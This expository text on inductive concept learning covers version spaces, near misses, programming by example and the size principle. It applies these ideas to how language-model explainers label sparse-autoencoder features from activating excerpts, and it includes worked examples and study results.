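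Even collecting every positive example would leave all four descriptions as candidates. Only nine of the 81 sentences contain both "dog" and "indoors", and all four descriptions cover all nine, so each has perfect recall. "Dog" and "indoors" each cover 27 sentences, so their precision is one third, while "any sentence" covers all 81, so its precision is one ninth.

A learner that always chose the narrowest description that fit the examples would have been right from the second example onwards. The first two examples are a tell-tale set for "dog and indoors", because no narrower description covers both. But the learner would be right only because of its rule of choosing the narrowest description. With positive examples alone, S and G can meet only at "any sentence". If the feature activated on all 81 sentences, two that differed in every position would be enough to prove it.

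### Close and distant negatives

A single negative example can now rule out descriptions that the remaining seven positive ones couldn't. "The old cat slept indoors" fits both "indoors" and "any sentence" but doesn't activate the feature, so the learner can discard those two descriptions, leaving "dog and indoors" and "dog". "The old dog slept outside" doesn't activate the feature either, which rules out "dog" and leaves only "dog and indoors".

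"The old cat slept outside" is less informative because both the animal and the place are wrong. Only one of the four candidates, "any sentence", covers it, so the other three remain. The learner knows that the animal, the place, or both matter, but not which.

But counting descriptions understates the value of this distant negative. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* points out that a learner can confidently classify an unseen input whenever all the remaining descriptions agree on it. The table shows how many of the 72 inactive sentences the learner can confidently call inactive.

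| Evidence after the first two positives | Descriptions left | Sentences known to be inactive |
|---|---|---|
| All seven other positives | 4 | 0 |
| "The old cat slept outside" | 3 | 36 |
| "The old cat slept indoors" | 2 | 54 |
| "The old cat slept indoors" and "The old dog slept outside" | 1 | 72 |

Without a negative example, the learner can't confidently call any sentence inactive, because the description "any sentence" is still a candidate. One distant negative example rules out that description, and the learner can then confidently call half of the inactive sentences inactive. Additional distant negatives add nothing, because the three remaining descriptions already exclude them.

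The same calculation works for any number of attributes. If the narrowest description requires k particular values and the learner has seen no negative examples, 2ᵏ descriptions remain. A negative example that differs from the narrowest description in d of these values rules out

2ᵏ⁻ᵈ

of them, because a description covers it only if it leaves all d positions free. One difference removes half of the version space, two remove a quarter, and ten remove less than a thousandth.

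*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* illustrates the effect of a moderately distant negative in its main example. The learner must work out on which days Aldo enjoys a water sport, from six attributes of the weather and water. The language has 973 descriptions. After two days that Aldo enjoyed, the narrowest description requires five values, so 32 descriptions remain. The next day is rainy and cold with a changing forecast, and Aldo doesn't enjoy it. This day differs in three of the five values, so it removes only four descriptions. G now has three members, "sunny", "warm" and "steady forecast", because any one of these differences could be the reason. Aldo then enjoys a sunny, warm day with a changing forecast, which removes "steady forecast" from G and leaves six descriptions.

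G can become very large if this keeps happening. The chapter cites Haussler's (1988) result that G can grow exponentially with the number of examples, even in a language this simple. Negatives with one difference avoid the problem because they can narrow a description in only one way.

In the 81-sentence example, half of the inactive sentences are close negatives, meaning that they are wrong in only one of the two positions that matter. A learner drawing inactive sentences at random would therefore soon see both kinds it needs. If each position instead had 100 equally likely words, the feature would activate on one input in 10,000, which is roughly the upper limit that Paulo and colleagues gave for SAE features. About 98% of random negatives would then be wrong in both positions, and the learner would need about 150 of them on average to see both kinds of close negative. A learner that could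 choose its inputs would need only two. Words in real text are not equally likely, but the calculation shows why random negatives are inefficient for rare features.

### Winston's near misses

In his 1970 doctoral dissertation, Patrick Winston built a program around close negatives, which he called near misses. The program learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes made of children's blocks. It described each scene as a network of objects and relations, such as one block supporting another.

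The program first received an arch, with a brick lying across two upright blocks, and stored its description. The next scene had the same blocks, but the uprights touched, and the teacher said it was not an arch. The program compared the two descriptions, found the contact between the uprights and added a rule that they must not touch. In another near miss, the uprights didn't support the top block, so the program added a rule that they must. The first arch alone couldn't show that support was essential, because support was just one of many facts in its description.

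Winston's program kept a single description and revised it, whereas candidate elimination keeps all the possible descriptions. A single description is enough if the teacher chooses near misses that each have one obvious explanation. But even a small change to a scene can alter several relations, and the program then had to pick the most important difference. If it picked the wrong one, it added a rule that the example didn't justify. Candidate elimination would put every possible explanation in G and keep each one until later examples ruled it out.

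The last example in the lesson was positive, an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick. The program changed its description of the top to "prism", the smallest of its categories that contained both shapes, rather than to "brick or wedge". If the top had been a pyramid, the program would have had to use the broader category "object". Generalising in this way lets it recognise arches with tops it has never seen, but only because it uses existing categories in preference to lists.

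### Why the language must be restricted

If a language allows descriptions such as "brick" and "wedge" to be joined with "or" without limit, the learner can no longer generalise. The narrowest description that fits is always a list of the positive examples seen so far, and the broadest is always "anything except the negative examples seen so far".

With 81 sentences, such a language can describe 2⁸¹ different sets, or about 2 × 10²⁴. If the learner has seen only the nine positive sentences, each of the remaining 72 could still be in the set or not, so 2⁷² descriptions fit. A vote among these descriptions would tie on every unseen sentence. For each description that covers "The old cat slept indoors", for example, there is another that differs only by leaving this sentence out. Close negatives are no better than distant ones here, since each negative rules out only one sentence, and the learner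 has to see all 81 sentences to find the right description.

*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* concludes that a learner without prior assumptions about the target "has no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances". It calls these assumptions the learner's inductive bias. For candidate elimination, the bias is the assumption that the language contains a correct description of the target. If it does and the labels are correct, all the algorithm's conclusions follow by deduction.

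The algorithm fails if the language has no description that fits the feature. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) warn in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* that a learner with a fixed language may be unable to describe a new concept and therefore unable to learn it. Suppose a feature activates on sentences about dogs or cats but not horses. In the language of 256 descriptions, once the learner has seen a positive example with "dog" and another with "cat", it must leave the animal unspecified. A negative example that differs from one of the positives only in having "horse" then rules out every remaining description, leaving the version space empty. Utgoff and Mitchell propose a framework for extending the language automatically in such cases.

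But the learner can detect the problem only because of the negative example. "Any sentence" fits every possible collection of positive examples, so with positives alone the version space never becomes empty. The learner would settle on a description that includes horses, with no sign that its description language was inadequate. Explanations of polysemantic features are prone to this error. If an explainer looks for one category that contains two unrelated kinds of input, the narrowest one it can find may be extremely broad, but it will still cover every excerpt.

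### Noise and activation strength

Candidate elimination permanently removes any description that an example contradicts, so a single wrong label can remove the correct description. An example whose activation is near the threshold can be mislabeled as positive or negative, and the two errors have different effects.

Suppose "The old cat slept indoors" has an activation slightly above the threshold, although the feature is really about dogs indoors. If the learner counts it as positive, the narrowest description widens from "dog and indoors" to "indoors". If the data contain only positives, no later example can narrow the description again, and the learner gets no warning of the mistake.

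Now suppose the learner has seen only "The old dog slept indoors" when it receives "The young dog slept indoors", wrongly labeled as a negative. It concludes that the feature requires "old", which removes the correct description and seven others. When "The small dog ate indoors" arrives as a positive, no description fits all three examples. The version space is now empty, so either a label is wrong or the description language cannot express the feature, but the learner cannot tell which.

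*Generalizing Version Spaces* calls strict consistency with the data a fundamental limitation of the method and partly relaxes that requirement. Its algorithm forms a version space for each piece of evidence and keeps the descriptions common to all of them. Each version space can be any set with suitable boundaries, not just the set of descriptions that fit an example exactly. In principle, a doubtful example could contribute a larger set that includes descriptions the example seems to contradict.

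When activations are graded, the correct description depends on the threshold above which an example counts as positive. If the feature has an activation of 8 on dogs indoors, 2 on dogs elsewhere and 0 on everything else, "dog and indoors" is correct at a threshold of 5 and "dog" is correct at a threshold of 0. Combining examples labelled with different thresholds can leave no description that fits them all, even when every measurement is accurate.

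One remedy is to count activations above 5 as positive and activations of 0 as negative, and leave those in between unlabeled. This avoids errors on borderline cases, but it also leaves out the close negative example that would distinguish "dog and indoors" from "dog", so both descriptions remain. Keeping both is reasonable for this feature, because each is correct at some threshold and together they convey more about the activations than either does alone.

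### The explainer's choice

A language model that reads excerpts that activate a feature and returns a phrase is selecting from a version space, the set of descriptions consistent with those excerpts. The excerpts rule out descriptions that are too narrow, and the model's own biases determine which of the remaining descriptions it returns.

Some biases exclude descriptions from the language, while others only rank the descriptions that fit the examples. A learner that always picks the narrowest description has a ranking bias that is easy to state. An explainer's ranking comes from its training and its prompt, and is much harder to state. It may favour short phrases, familiar categories or the kind of label used in other interpretability work. If features usually correspond to familiar categories, an explainer that favours such categories will often be right, for the same reason that Winston's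 program was right to prefer "prism" to a list.

The label alone doesn't show how much it depends on the explainer's preferences. An explainer might answer "dogs" because its excerpts rule out every other reasonable candidate, or because it preferred "dogs" to "pets", "animals at home" and many others that also fit. Candidate elimination would report both boundaries. With positive examples alone, the upper boundary would always be "anything", so a reader could see that the examples didn't limit how general the description could be.

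Nobody can run candidate elimination exactly on English descriptions. The algorithm needs to find the smallest broadening of a description that covers a new example, and English doesn't define one. If the description is "dog" and the new example is a cat, the broader description could be "pet", "furry animal" or "carnivore", none of which contains the others. An explainer could still list several descriptions that fit its excerpts, including the narrowest and broadest plausible ones. This list wouldn't be the whole version space, but it would show which close negatives to look for, such as a wolf, which is a furry carnivore but not a pet.

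Asking the same explainer for a label several times is a poor way to find other descriptions that fit the excerpts. An explainer strongly biased toward "pet" may produce that label every time, however many other descriptions fit.

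## Programming by example and restricted description languages

In programming by example, a user supplies a few inputs and the outputs they should give, and a system searches for a program that produces those outputs. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) points out that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs, which differ on other inputs. An explainer labelling a feature from a handful of excerpts faces a similar problem. Programming by example still often succeeds after one or two examples, partly because it uses restricted languages and careful ranking, which labelling can borrow, and partly because it has a kind of evidence that labelling mostly lacks.

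### One pair, many programs

Suppose a spreadsheet user types "706" next to the phone number "425-706-7709". Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, lists five of the many programs that would produce this output. Here are three of them, with their outputs if the next number has a country code:

| Program | 425-706-7709 | 1-425-706-7709 |
|---|---|---|
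| The second number | 706 | 425 |
| The second-to-last run of letters or digits | 706 | 706 |
| Everything between the first and last hyphens | 706 | 425-706 |

The first row of the spreadsheet gives no reason to prefer any of these. If the user fills in "706" for the second row as well, only one of the three fits both rows.

Gulwani's method, which became Excel's Flash Fill command, finds all the programs in its language that fit the examples and then ranks them. To do this in a fraction of a second, it needs a compact way to store them.

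### Storing the programs that fit

The descriptions in Mitchell's version spaces only sort inputs into those they cover and those they don't. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues extended version spaces to functions with any kind of output in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (2001). Their text editor, SMARTedit, records a user doing the first round or two of a repetitive edit and infers a program to do the rest.

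Suppose the user moves the cursor from row 5, column 1 to row 6, column 1. The row rule could be "row 6" or "the next row", and the column rule could be "column 1" or "the same column", so four programs fit. SMARTedit stores the row rules and column rules separately, in what Lau and colleagues call an independent join, and combines them only when necessary. Storage grows with the sum of the numbers of rules and the number of programs grows with their product, so ten independent choices between two rules need 20 entries to represent 1,024 programs. If the user next moves from row 8, column 3 to row 9, column 1, only "the next row" and "column 1" remain.

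The algebra has two other operations. A union combines version spaces of different kinds, such as a set of rules that use rows and columns and a set of rules that search for a string. A transform adapts a general version space to a particular use, for example by turning functions on whole numbers into functions on row numbers.

Gulwani applies the same principle to output strings. "425-706-7709" has 12 characters and therefore 13 positions, counting both ends. The algorithm draws an arrow from each position to every later one, which makes 78 arrows. Each arrow stands for one piece of the output and carries all the expressions that could produce that piece, whether by copying it from the input or by printing fixed text. Any route along the arrows from start to finish is a way to assemble the output, and there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 routes. If every arrow carried ten expressions, the graph would store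 780 expressions and represent

10 × 11¹¹ ≈ 2.9 × 10¹²

programs. A second example produces its own graph, and the algorithm intersects the two to keep the programs that fit both. Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012), in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, describe an extension that also looks up values in tables. Its structures contained between 100 and 2,000 symbols and typically represented 10²⁰ expressions.

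Gulwani's language also has conditionals, so a program can treat dates with slashes differently from dates with dots. Conditionals reintroduce the problem of unlimited "or", because a program could fit every example by giving each its own branch, without generalising to new inputs. The algorithm therefore groups the examples into as few branches as it can.

### Choosing one program

SMARTedit assigns a probability to every program it has stored and proposes the most probable output. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants to delete the comments from a web page's source code. The first comment comes right after the word "sample", so "move to after 'ample'" fits the user's first cursor movement as well as "move to before the comment's opening mark" does. The designers had given five-character search strings the highest probability. "Ample" has five characters and the opening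 mark has four, so SMARTedit first proposed the wrong position, with a probability of 36% against 26% for the correct one. After the user corrected it, the correct position had a probability of 93% in the next round.

Gulwani ranks programs by simplicity instead. Programs with fewer pieces come first, and copying from the input ranks above printing fixed text. A larger character class ranks above a smaller one, so "letters or digits" ranks above "digits". Gulwani describes this last rule as favouring generality.

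A preference for generality would be dangerous in labelling features, because positive examples can't correct a description that is too broad. It does little harm in a spreadsheet, because a program that is too general will produce a wrong string in some row, and the user can see it and type the right one. The tool helps by highlighting rows on which the stored programs disagree. In a test suite of more than 100 tasks, no task needed more than four rounds of interaction.

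Spreadsheet users also don't need to fully describe what they want. If every phone number in the sheet consists of digits, a program that matches any three characters works as well as one that matches three digits. But a description of a feature should also hold for texts nobody has collected yet, so the difference would matter there.

### What an output rules out

A function gives only one output for each input, so one example of "425-706-7709" becoming "706" rules out every program that gives a different output for that input. The user thus supplies implicit negatives without having to think of any wrong answers.

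Input-output pairs remove the main obstacle in Gold's theorem, which is that positive examples can't rule out a wrong guess that covers the whole target and more. Treat a function f as the set of its correct pairs (x, f(x)). Any other function g on the same inputs differs from f on some x, so g's set lacks the pair (x, f(x)) and can't cover all of f's. If every program on a numbered list gives an output for every input, Gold's method for labelled examples can therefore identify any of them from a stream of pairs that eventually includes every input.

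*Inducing Logic Programs without Explicit Negative Examples* (Zelle, Thompson and colleagues, 1995) measured how much implicit negatives help a learner of the English past tense. The learner received pairs such as "act" and "acted" and had to produce the past tense of new verbs. The researchers first gave it explicit negatives, made by pairing each verb with the past tenses of other verbs. With these, the learner tends to conclude that the past tense is any longer string that begins with the verb. This rule fits most of the positive pairs and almost none of the negatives, since another verb's past tense rarely begins with "act". But it allows "actor" and "actzz" as readily as "acted", so it is useless for producing the past tense.

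The learner then assumed output completeness, which means that the training data contain every correct past tense of each verb they include. It could therefore work out which outputs a candidate rule allows for "act" and count everything except "acted" as an error. With 100 training verbs, it produced the correct past tense for 55% of unseen verbs. With the explicit negatives, it learned almost nothing useful.

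The assumption also lets the learner estimate how much too broad a rule is. If there are u possible words, the learner counts about u errors for a rule that allows any output for "act". For a rule that requires the output to begin with "act", it counts about u^(1/4), because the output has four parts, the three letters and whatever follows them, and the rule leaves only the last part open. With 10,000 possible words, the counts are about 10,000 and 10.

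*Induction of First-Order Decision Lists* (Mooney and Califf, 1995) notes that hand-made near misses, such as "acheed" for "ache", also help a great deal. But whoever makes them must already know roughly what the rule is. Output completeness provides the same evidence without requiring that knowledge.

All this depends on varied outputs. If a program only answers "yes" or "no" and every example is a "yes", the program that always answers "yes" fits them all. *FIDEX Filtering Spreadsheet Data using Examples* (2016) presents a system that learns such yes-or-no filters from both positive and negative strings.

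Even with negative examples, a tool can learn a filter that gives correct results for the wrong reason. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted to keep the page counts only for links in a "pictures" directory, and gave examples of counts to keep and counts to set to zero. The language had no expression for the word "pictures", but the tool produced correct results because the links in that directory were the only ones in the sheet with six slashes. On another website, the same filter would keep any link with six slashes. A description of a feature can likewise fit a whole corpus by coincidence.

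### Silent tokens in activating excerpts

An activating excerpt also contains some implicit negatives, the tokens on which the feature does not activate. SMARTedit, Lau and colleagues' system, uses the same kind of evidence. If a user moves the cursor past a "D" to reach "PBD", the system rules out "D" as the search string. It can therefore eliminate search strings that are too short, even though the user has only demonstrated correct behaviour.

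The difference is that researchers show the explainer only excerpts in which the feature activates somewhere, so every token on which it is inactive also comes from such an excerpt. Consider a feature that activates on "pitch" in texts about baseball. In "The catcher dropped the first pitch", the feature doesn't activate on "catcher", which is evidence against the description "baseball terms". But the excerpt is no evidence against the description "the word 'pitch' in any context". For that, the explainer would have to see the feature inactive on "pitch" in a text about singing or sales. Such texts don't activate the feature, so they are not in the collection unless they also mention a baseball pitch.

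Silent tokens, those in an activating excerpt on which the feature does not fire, can correct a description that covers too many words within the right contexts, but they rarely correct one that covers too many contexts. An activating excerpt thus rules out more than a bare positive example, which cannot rule out any description broader than the target, but less than an input-output pair, which rules out every other output for that input.

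### Restricted languages for features

Tools for programming by example have usually relied on a language designed for the task. *Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit* explains the trade-off: the more programs a language can express, the more examples the learner needs to find the right one. Lau and colleagues quote a standard bound that shows how the number grows. If the language can express H programs and the examples are random, then

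m > (1/ε)(ln H + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every program still in the version space has an error rate of at most ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a language of 256 programs needs 86 examples, and one of 10²⁰ programs needs 491. The growth is slow, but the bound assumes random inputs with their correct outputs, which an explainer doesn't get.

One response is to keep an expressive language and have a language model rank the programs. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* does this for Python, combining a language model's probabilities for different programs with a method for choosing which inputs to ask about. On the CodeARC benchmark, this improved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model working alone, with up to 10.5 fewer examples. However, the model's probabilities were often poorly calibrated,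 which limited the method's accuracy. An explainer that writes English depends on a similar ranking, but in the standard procedure it can't ask about any inputs.

The other response is to restrict the language. An early example for features was Neuron to Graph, a tool Foote and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trims each activating excerpt to the tokens that matter for the activation, creates variants of the excerpt, and combines the results into a graph of token patterns. The graph can predict activations on new text, so researchers can check it against the neuron without a language model to interpret the graph. But a graph built from particular tokens is poorly suited to expressing an open category such as colours.

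#### Semantic regexes

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, propose a language that can express categories. Its name comes from regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. The researchers examined thousands of features on Neuronpedia by hand and added a component to the language whenever they found a recurring pattern that it could not yet express. The language has three primitives, called symbols, lexemes and fields, which can be modified in several ways:

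| Component | Example | Text it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | exactly "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" and other colours |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Green" in "Green Party", but not "green" in "green apple" |
| Optional part | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "a red rose", "a daisy" |

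Components can also appear in sequence or as alternatives separated by a vertical bar. For example, "the last name of a politician when it follows their title" becomes `[:field political title:][:field last name:]`.

Boggust and colleagues tested the language on 100 features per layer from three collections of SAE features, one for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. GPT-4o-mini wrote each semantic regex from the feature's top ten activating examples and also acted as the scorer. The semantic regexes were about as accurate as ordinary English descriptions. The evidence is strongest for clarity, which measures whether texts written to fit a description activate the feature. A statistical test with a margin of 5% showed that semantic regexes were no worse on this score in any of the three collections. For detection, which measures whether the scorer can use the description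 to tell activating excerpts from random ones, the test showed this only for GPT-2.

The semantic regexes were also shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for a baseline whose prompt was based on that of Paulo and colleagues and 55 for one based on that of Bills and colleagues. For one feature, the English description was a long phrase about the number 54 as a year, a time or some other figure connected with events, while the semantic regex was `[:symbol 54:]`.

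Short formal descriptions are easier to compare. When Boggust and colleagues described the same feature five times from different random samples of its activating examples, the semantic regexes were identical in 33.6% of cases, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two English baselines. This consistency helps researchers find redundant features, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are correct, because a language with fewer ways to express an idea will produce more repetition even if the idea is too broad.

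A study with 24 AI experts tested more directly whether people could tell where a feature stops activating. For each of 12 features, participants read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. For nine of the features, they separated the two kinds of phrase at least as well with semantic regexes as with English descriptions. One feature activated on times followed by "p.m.". A participant who read the English description thought any evening time would activate it, but everyone who read `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m.". The researchers chose features whose descriptions were accurate, so the study shows how well people understand good descriptions, not how often an explainer finds them.

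#### One description per cluster

Polysemantic features are still a problem for semantic regexes. The language can join two unrelated meanings with a vertical bar, as in `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`, but features with many meanings often get long, incoherent lists of alternatives. PRISM, a method that Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, separates the meanings before the explainer sees them:

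1. Collect 1,000 excerpts from across the top 1% of the feature's activations.
2. Convert each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sort the excerpts into five clusters of similar ones.
3. Show the explainer the 20 most strongly activating excerpts from each cluster, and have it write one description per cluster.

The result is a union of at most five descriptions, and Wright's theorem shows why such a limit can matter. Clustering also removes the need to fit unrelated excerpts into a single category, which can make descriptions too broad.

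Kopf and colleagues tested each description by having a language model write ten texts to fit it. They then calculated how often one of these texts activated the feature more strongly than a random text did, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE features | Gemma Scope SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
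| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Best method with one description | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The best of five descriptions has an obvious advantage over a single one, and PRISM's average score beats the best competing score only for GPT-2 XL neurons. Its results are weakest for SAE features, and Kopf and colleagues take this as further support for recent doubts about whether SAEs make networks easier to interpret.

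PRISM still uses only activating excerpts, and its unmarked tokens are weaker negative evidence because it marks a token only if its activation is above the 90th percentile for that excerpt. An unmarked token may therefore be moderately active. An explainer that treats every unmarked token as a negative could make the description too narrow, while one that ignores unmarked tokens loses the implicit negatives.

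### When the language contains a broader category

Boggust and colleagues report that their method described a feature that activates on famous musicians, such as "Taylor Swift", as `[:field musician:]`. This description wrongly implies that "guitarist" would also activate the feature strongly. The precise notation makes the mistake easy to spot but did not prevent it.

The language restricts grammar but not vocabulary, since a field's label can be any English phrase. It therefore contains both `[:field pet:]` and `[:field animal:]`, and every text about a pet fits both. It also allows any number of symbols as alternatives, so it contains every finite list of surnames as well as `[:field surname:]`. By Gold's theorem, no learner can identify all of these from positive examples alone.

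If the description language had a fixed vocabulary of fields and a limit on description length, it would be finite and therefore identifiable in the limit. Even then, if an explainer chose `[:field animal:]` for a pets feature, no activating excerpt would contradict that description, since pets are animals.

The grammar does provide a partial order of generality, which English lacks. For example, removing the context from `@{:context baseball:}([:symbol pitch:])` gives `[:symbol pitch:]`, which covers the word in any text. Replacing the symbol with a lexeme then adds "pitches" and "pitching". Each step broadens the description and shows which inputs would distinguish it from the previous one. A researcher can test the first step with a sentence about a singer's pitch.

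## Preferring the smallest description that fits

When the descriptions in a language are ordered by generality, a learner can follow the rule of always guessing the narrowest one that covers the examples. In the language of 256 descriptions, this rule found "dog and indoors" after two sentences, but only because the two happened to differ in both of the words that don't matter. A learner in Gold's model can't count on this, since the examples may arrive in the least helpful order. Researchers who collect excerpts from a corpus don't face an adversarial order, and if the excerpts are a random sample of the inputs that activate the feature, they can calculate how many the rule needs. A random sample also provides evidence against descriptions that are too broad, even though no example contradicts them.

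### Why the narrowest description is safe

If the inputs are points on a sheet of paper and every description is an upright rectangle, a learner that sees some points from inside an unknown rectangle can draw the smallest rectangle that contains them. This guess can't extend beyond the unknown rectangle, because it lies inside every rectangle that contains the points. Further points can only move its sides outwards, towards the true edges.

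This works because the overlap of two upright rectangles, if there is one, is also an upright rectangle. *Some Results on Learning* (Natarajan, 1989) gives the general condition, which is that the language must be closed under intersection. For any two descriptions in the language, there must be a third that covers exactly the inputs they share. The overlap of all the descriptions that fit the examples is then also in the language, and it is the narrowest description that fits. Since the correct description also fits the examples, this guess lies inside it. The guess may miss activating inputs, but it never covers an inactive one, so its precision is perfect from the first example and only its recall has to improve.

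The language of 256 descriptions meets the condition if we add a description that covers nothing, for a total of 257. The overlap of "dog" and "indoors" is already in the language as "dog and indoors", but no sentence fits both "dog" and "cat", so their overlap needs the empty description.

To see how fast recall grows, let ε be the share of activating inputs that the learner may miss, and let δ be the acceptable probability of missing more than that.

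1. A description that misses more than ε of the activating inputs covers a random one with probability below 1 − ε.
2. It covers all of m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. With |H| descriptions in the language, the probability that any such description covers all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm).
4. This is no greater than δ if

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

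For 257 descriptions and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 171 examples. Lau and colleagues quoted the same bound for labelled examples, but here every example is positive.

The guarantee applies only to positive examples. The 5% is a share of the activating inputs, not all inputs, with each weighted by how often the sampling process produces it. For a rare feature, this standard is much stricter than Yan and colleagues' accuracy guarantee. If a feature activates on one input in 10,000, a description that covers no inputs is 99.99% accurate but has zero recall.

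The bound holds for any distribution of examples, so it is usually pessimistic. If the nine sentences with "dog" and "indoors" are equally likely, five random ones identify the description about 98% of the time. The rule fails only if all five share an adjective or all five share a verb, and each case has a probability of 1 in 81.

### Languages without a useful narrowest description

Natarajan proves that a learner that must never overshoot needs a language closed under intersection. Suppose a language has "pet" and "farm animal" but no description of the animals that are both, and every example is a sheepdog or a farm cat. The target could be either description, so a safe guess has to lie inside both. If the learner may miss almost nothing, the guess also has to cover their whole overlap, and the language has no description that does this.

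When descriptions can contain only a limited number of alternatives, there may be no single smallest description that fits the examples. Suppose a polysemantic feature activates on texts about rivers, lawyers and recipes, but the language allows only two alternatives. The learner then has to put two of these topics into one category. There are three ways to do this, and it may be that none of the resulting descriptions is contained in another. The class may still be identifiable in the limit by Wright's theorem, but the learner no longer has a guess that is sure not to be too broad.

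English has the opposite problem. Anyone can join two English descriptions with "and", so their overlap always has a description. But English can also express every list, so the narrowest description never goes beyond the examples. The second condition of Natarajan's theorem excludes such languages by requiring the logarithm of the number of descriptions to grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the inputs. With 1,000 surnames there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, and the formula requires 13,923 examples, or about 14 for each surname, which leaves a learner little need to generalise.

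### The size principle

The rule of the narrowest description makes the same guess whether it has seen one pet or a hundred identical ones. A learner that works with probabilities can do better. Tenenbaum developed a theory of how people learn rectangles from a few positive examples, and Tenenbaum and Griffiths made it part of a general account of generalisation. It rests on the assumption that the examples come at random from the target set. If description h is correct and covers |h| equally likely inputs, each example has a probability of 1/|h|, so n examples have the likelihood

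(1/|h|)ⁿ

as long as h covers them all, and zero otherwise. This is the size principle.

Suppose "pet" covers 1,000 inputs and "animal" covers 10,000. One example of a pet is ten times as likely under "pet" as under "animal", and three are 1,000 times as likely. The three examples are also consistent with "animal", but if that were the correct description, nine out of ten random examples would be animals that aren't pets, so three pets in a row would be very unlikely.

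The learner multiplies this ratio by the prior odds, which express how plausible each description was before the learner saw any examples. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, point out that if every possible set of inputs were equally plausible beforehand, a learner using the size principle would always choose the bare list of examples.

A suitable prior lets the learner choose between lists and categories, which Gold's learner could not do. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common surnames, and the prior gives "any surname" a probability of one half and divides the rest evenly among the 8.25 × 10¹² possible lists of five. After five examples with five different surnames, the list of those five has a likelihood 3.2 × 10¹¹ times as high as "any surname", but its prior was so small that "any surname" is still 26 times as probable. If the next five examples only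 repeat the same surnames, which would give Gold's learner no new information, the list becomes about 12 billion times as probable as "any surname".

This doesn't conflict with Charikar and colleagues' result on random draws, because their learner doesn't know the distribution, whereas this one assumes all surnames are equally common. In real text a few surnames are far more common than others, so we should expect some repetition even when the feature responds to all of them.

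#### Size in a corpus

For excerpts from a corpus, the size of a description is therefore how much of the corpus it covers, not how many conceivable inputs it fits. Each example favours "pet" over "animal" by 10 to 1 if the corpus contains ten times as many texts about animals as about pets, but by only 1.25 to 1 if 80% of its texts about animals are about pets. The table shows how many random positive examples it takes to favour the narrower of two nested descriptions by 20 to 1, if both were equally plausible at first.

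| Share of the broader description's texts that the narrower one covers | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The size principle can rule out descriptions that are far too broad, but it is poor at finding exactly where a feature's boundary lies. If one in a thousand of the texts covered by "pet or wolf" is about wolves, a learner needs about 3,000 positive examples to tell that description from "pet". A single wolf text on which the feature is inactive would rule out "pet or wolf".

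### Word-learning experiments

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people reason this way when they learn a new word. In their first experiment, 22 adults helped a puppet who spoke another language. They saw one or three pictures with a label such as "fep", then picked out the other feps from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The three examples were either very similar, such as three Dalmatians, or more varied, such as three kinds of dog or three kinds of animal.

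In a later experiment with toys, 36 children aged three and four answered yes or no for each of ten objects. Children who saw a single object heard its label three times, so both groups heard the same number of labels. The table describes the results in terms of dogs, but they are averages over all three kinds of object.

| Examples | Adults choosing other dogs | Adults choosing other animals | Children choosing other dogs | Children choosing other animals |
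|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three kinds of dog | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

(The children saw terriers instead of Dalmatians.)

Adults extended the word to other dogs far less often after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one, even though the two additional Dalmatians ruled out no further descriptions. A learner that only eliminated contradicted descriptions would have given the same answer in both cases. Adults weren't simply choosing the narrowest description either, since most extended the word to other dogs after one Dalmatian. The correlation between Xu and Tenenbaum's model and the adults' average answers was 0.89, and it rose to 0.99 when the model gave everyday categories such as "dog" ten times their usual prior weight. The model fit the children's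 answers without this adjustment.

Other researchers had found that the narrowing disappeared when people saw the examples one at a time. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, investigated the disagreement with 12 experiments and 600 participants. The narrowing was large in all six experiments that began with single examples, whether the pictures appeared together or in sequence, and absent in the six that began with sets of three. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had seen three examples first still had them in mind when they saw one.

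### How the examples were chosen

The size principle is valid only if the examples are drawn from the target set. *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (Navarro, Dry and Lee) calls this strong sampling. In weak sampling, someone picks inputs without regard to the target set and then checks whether each belongs to it.

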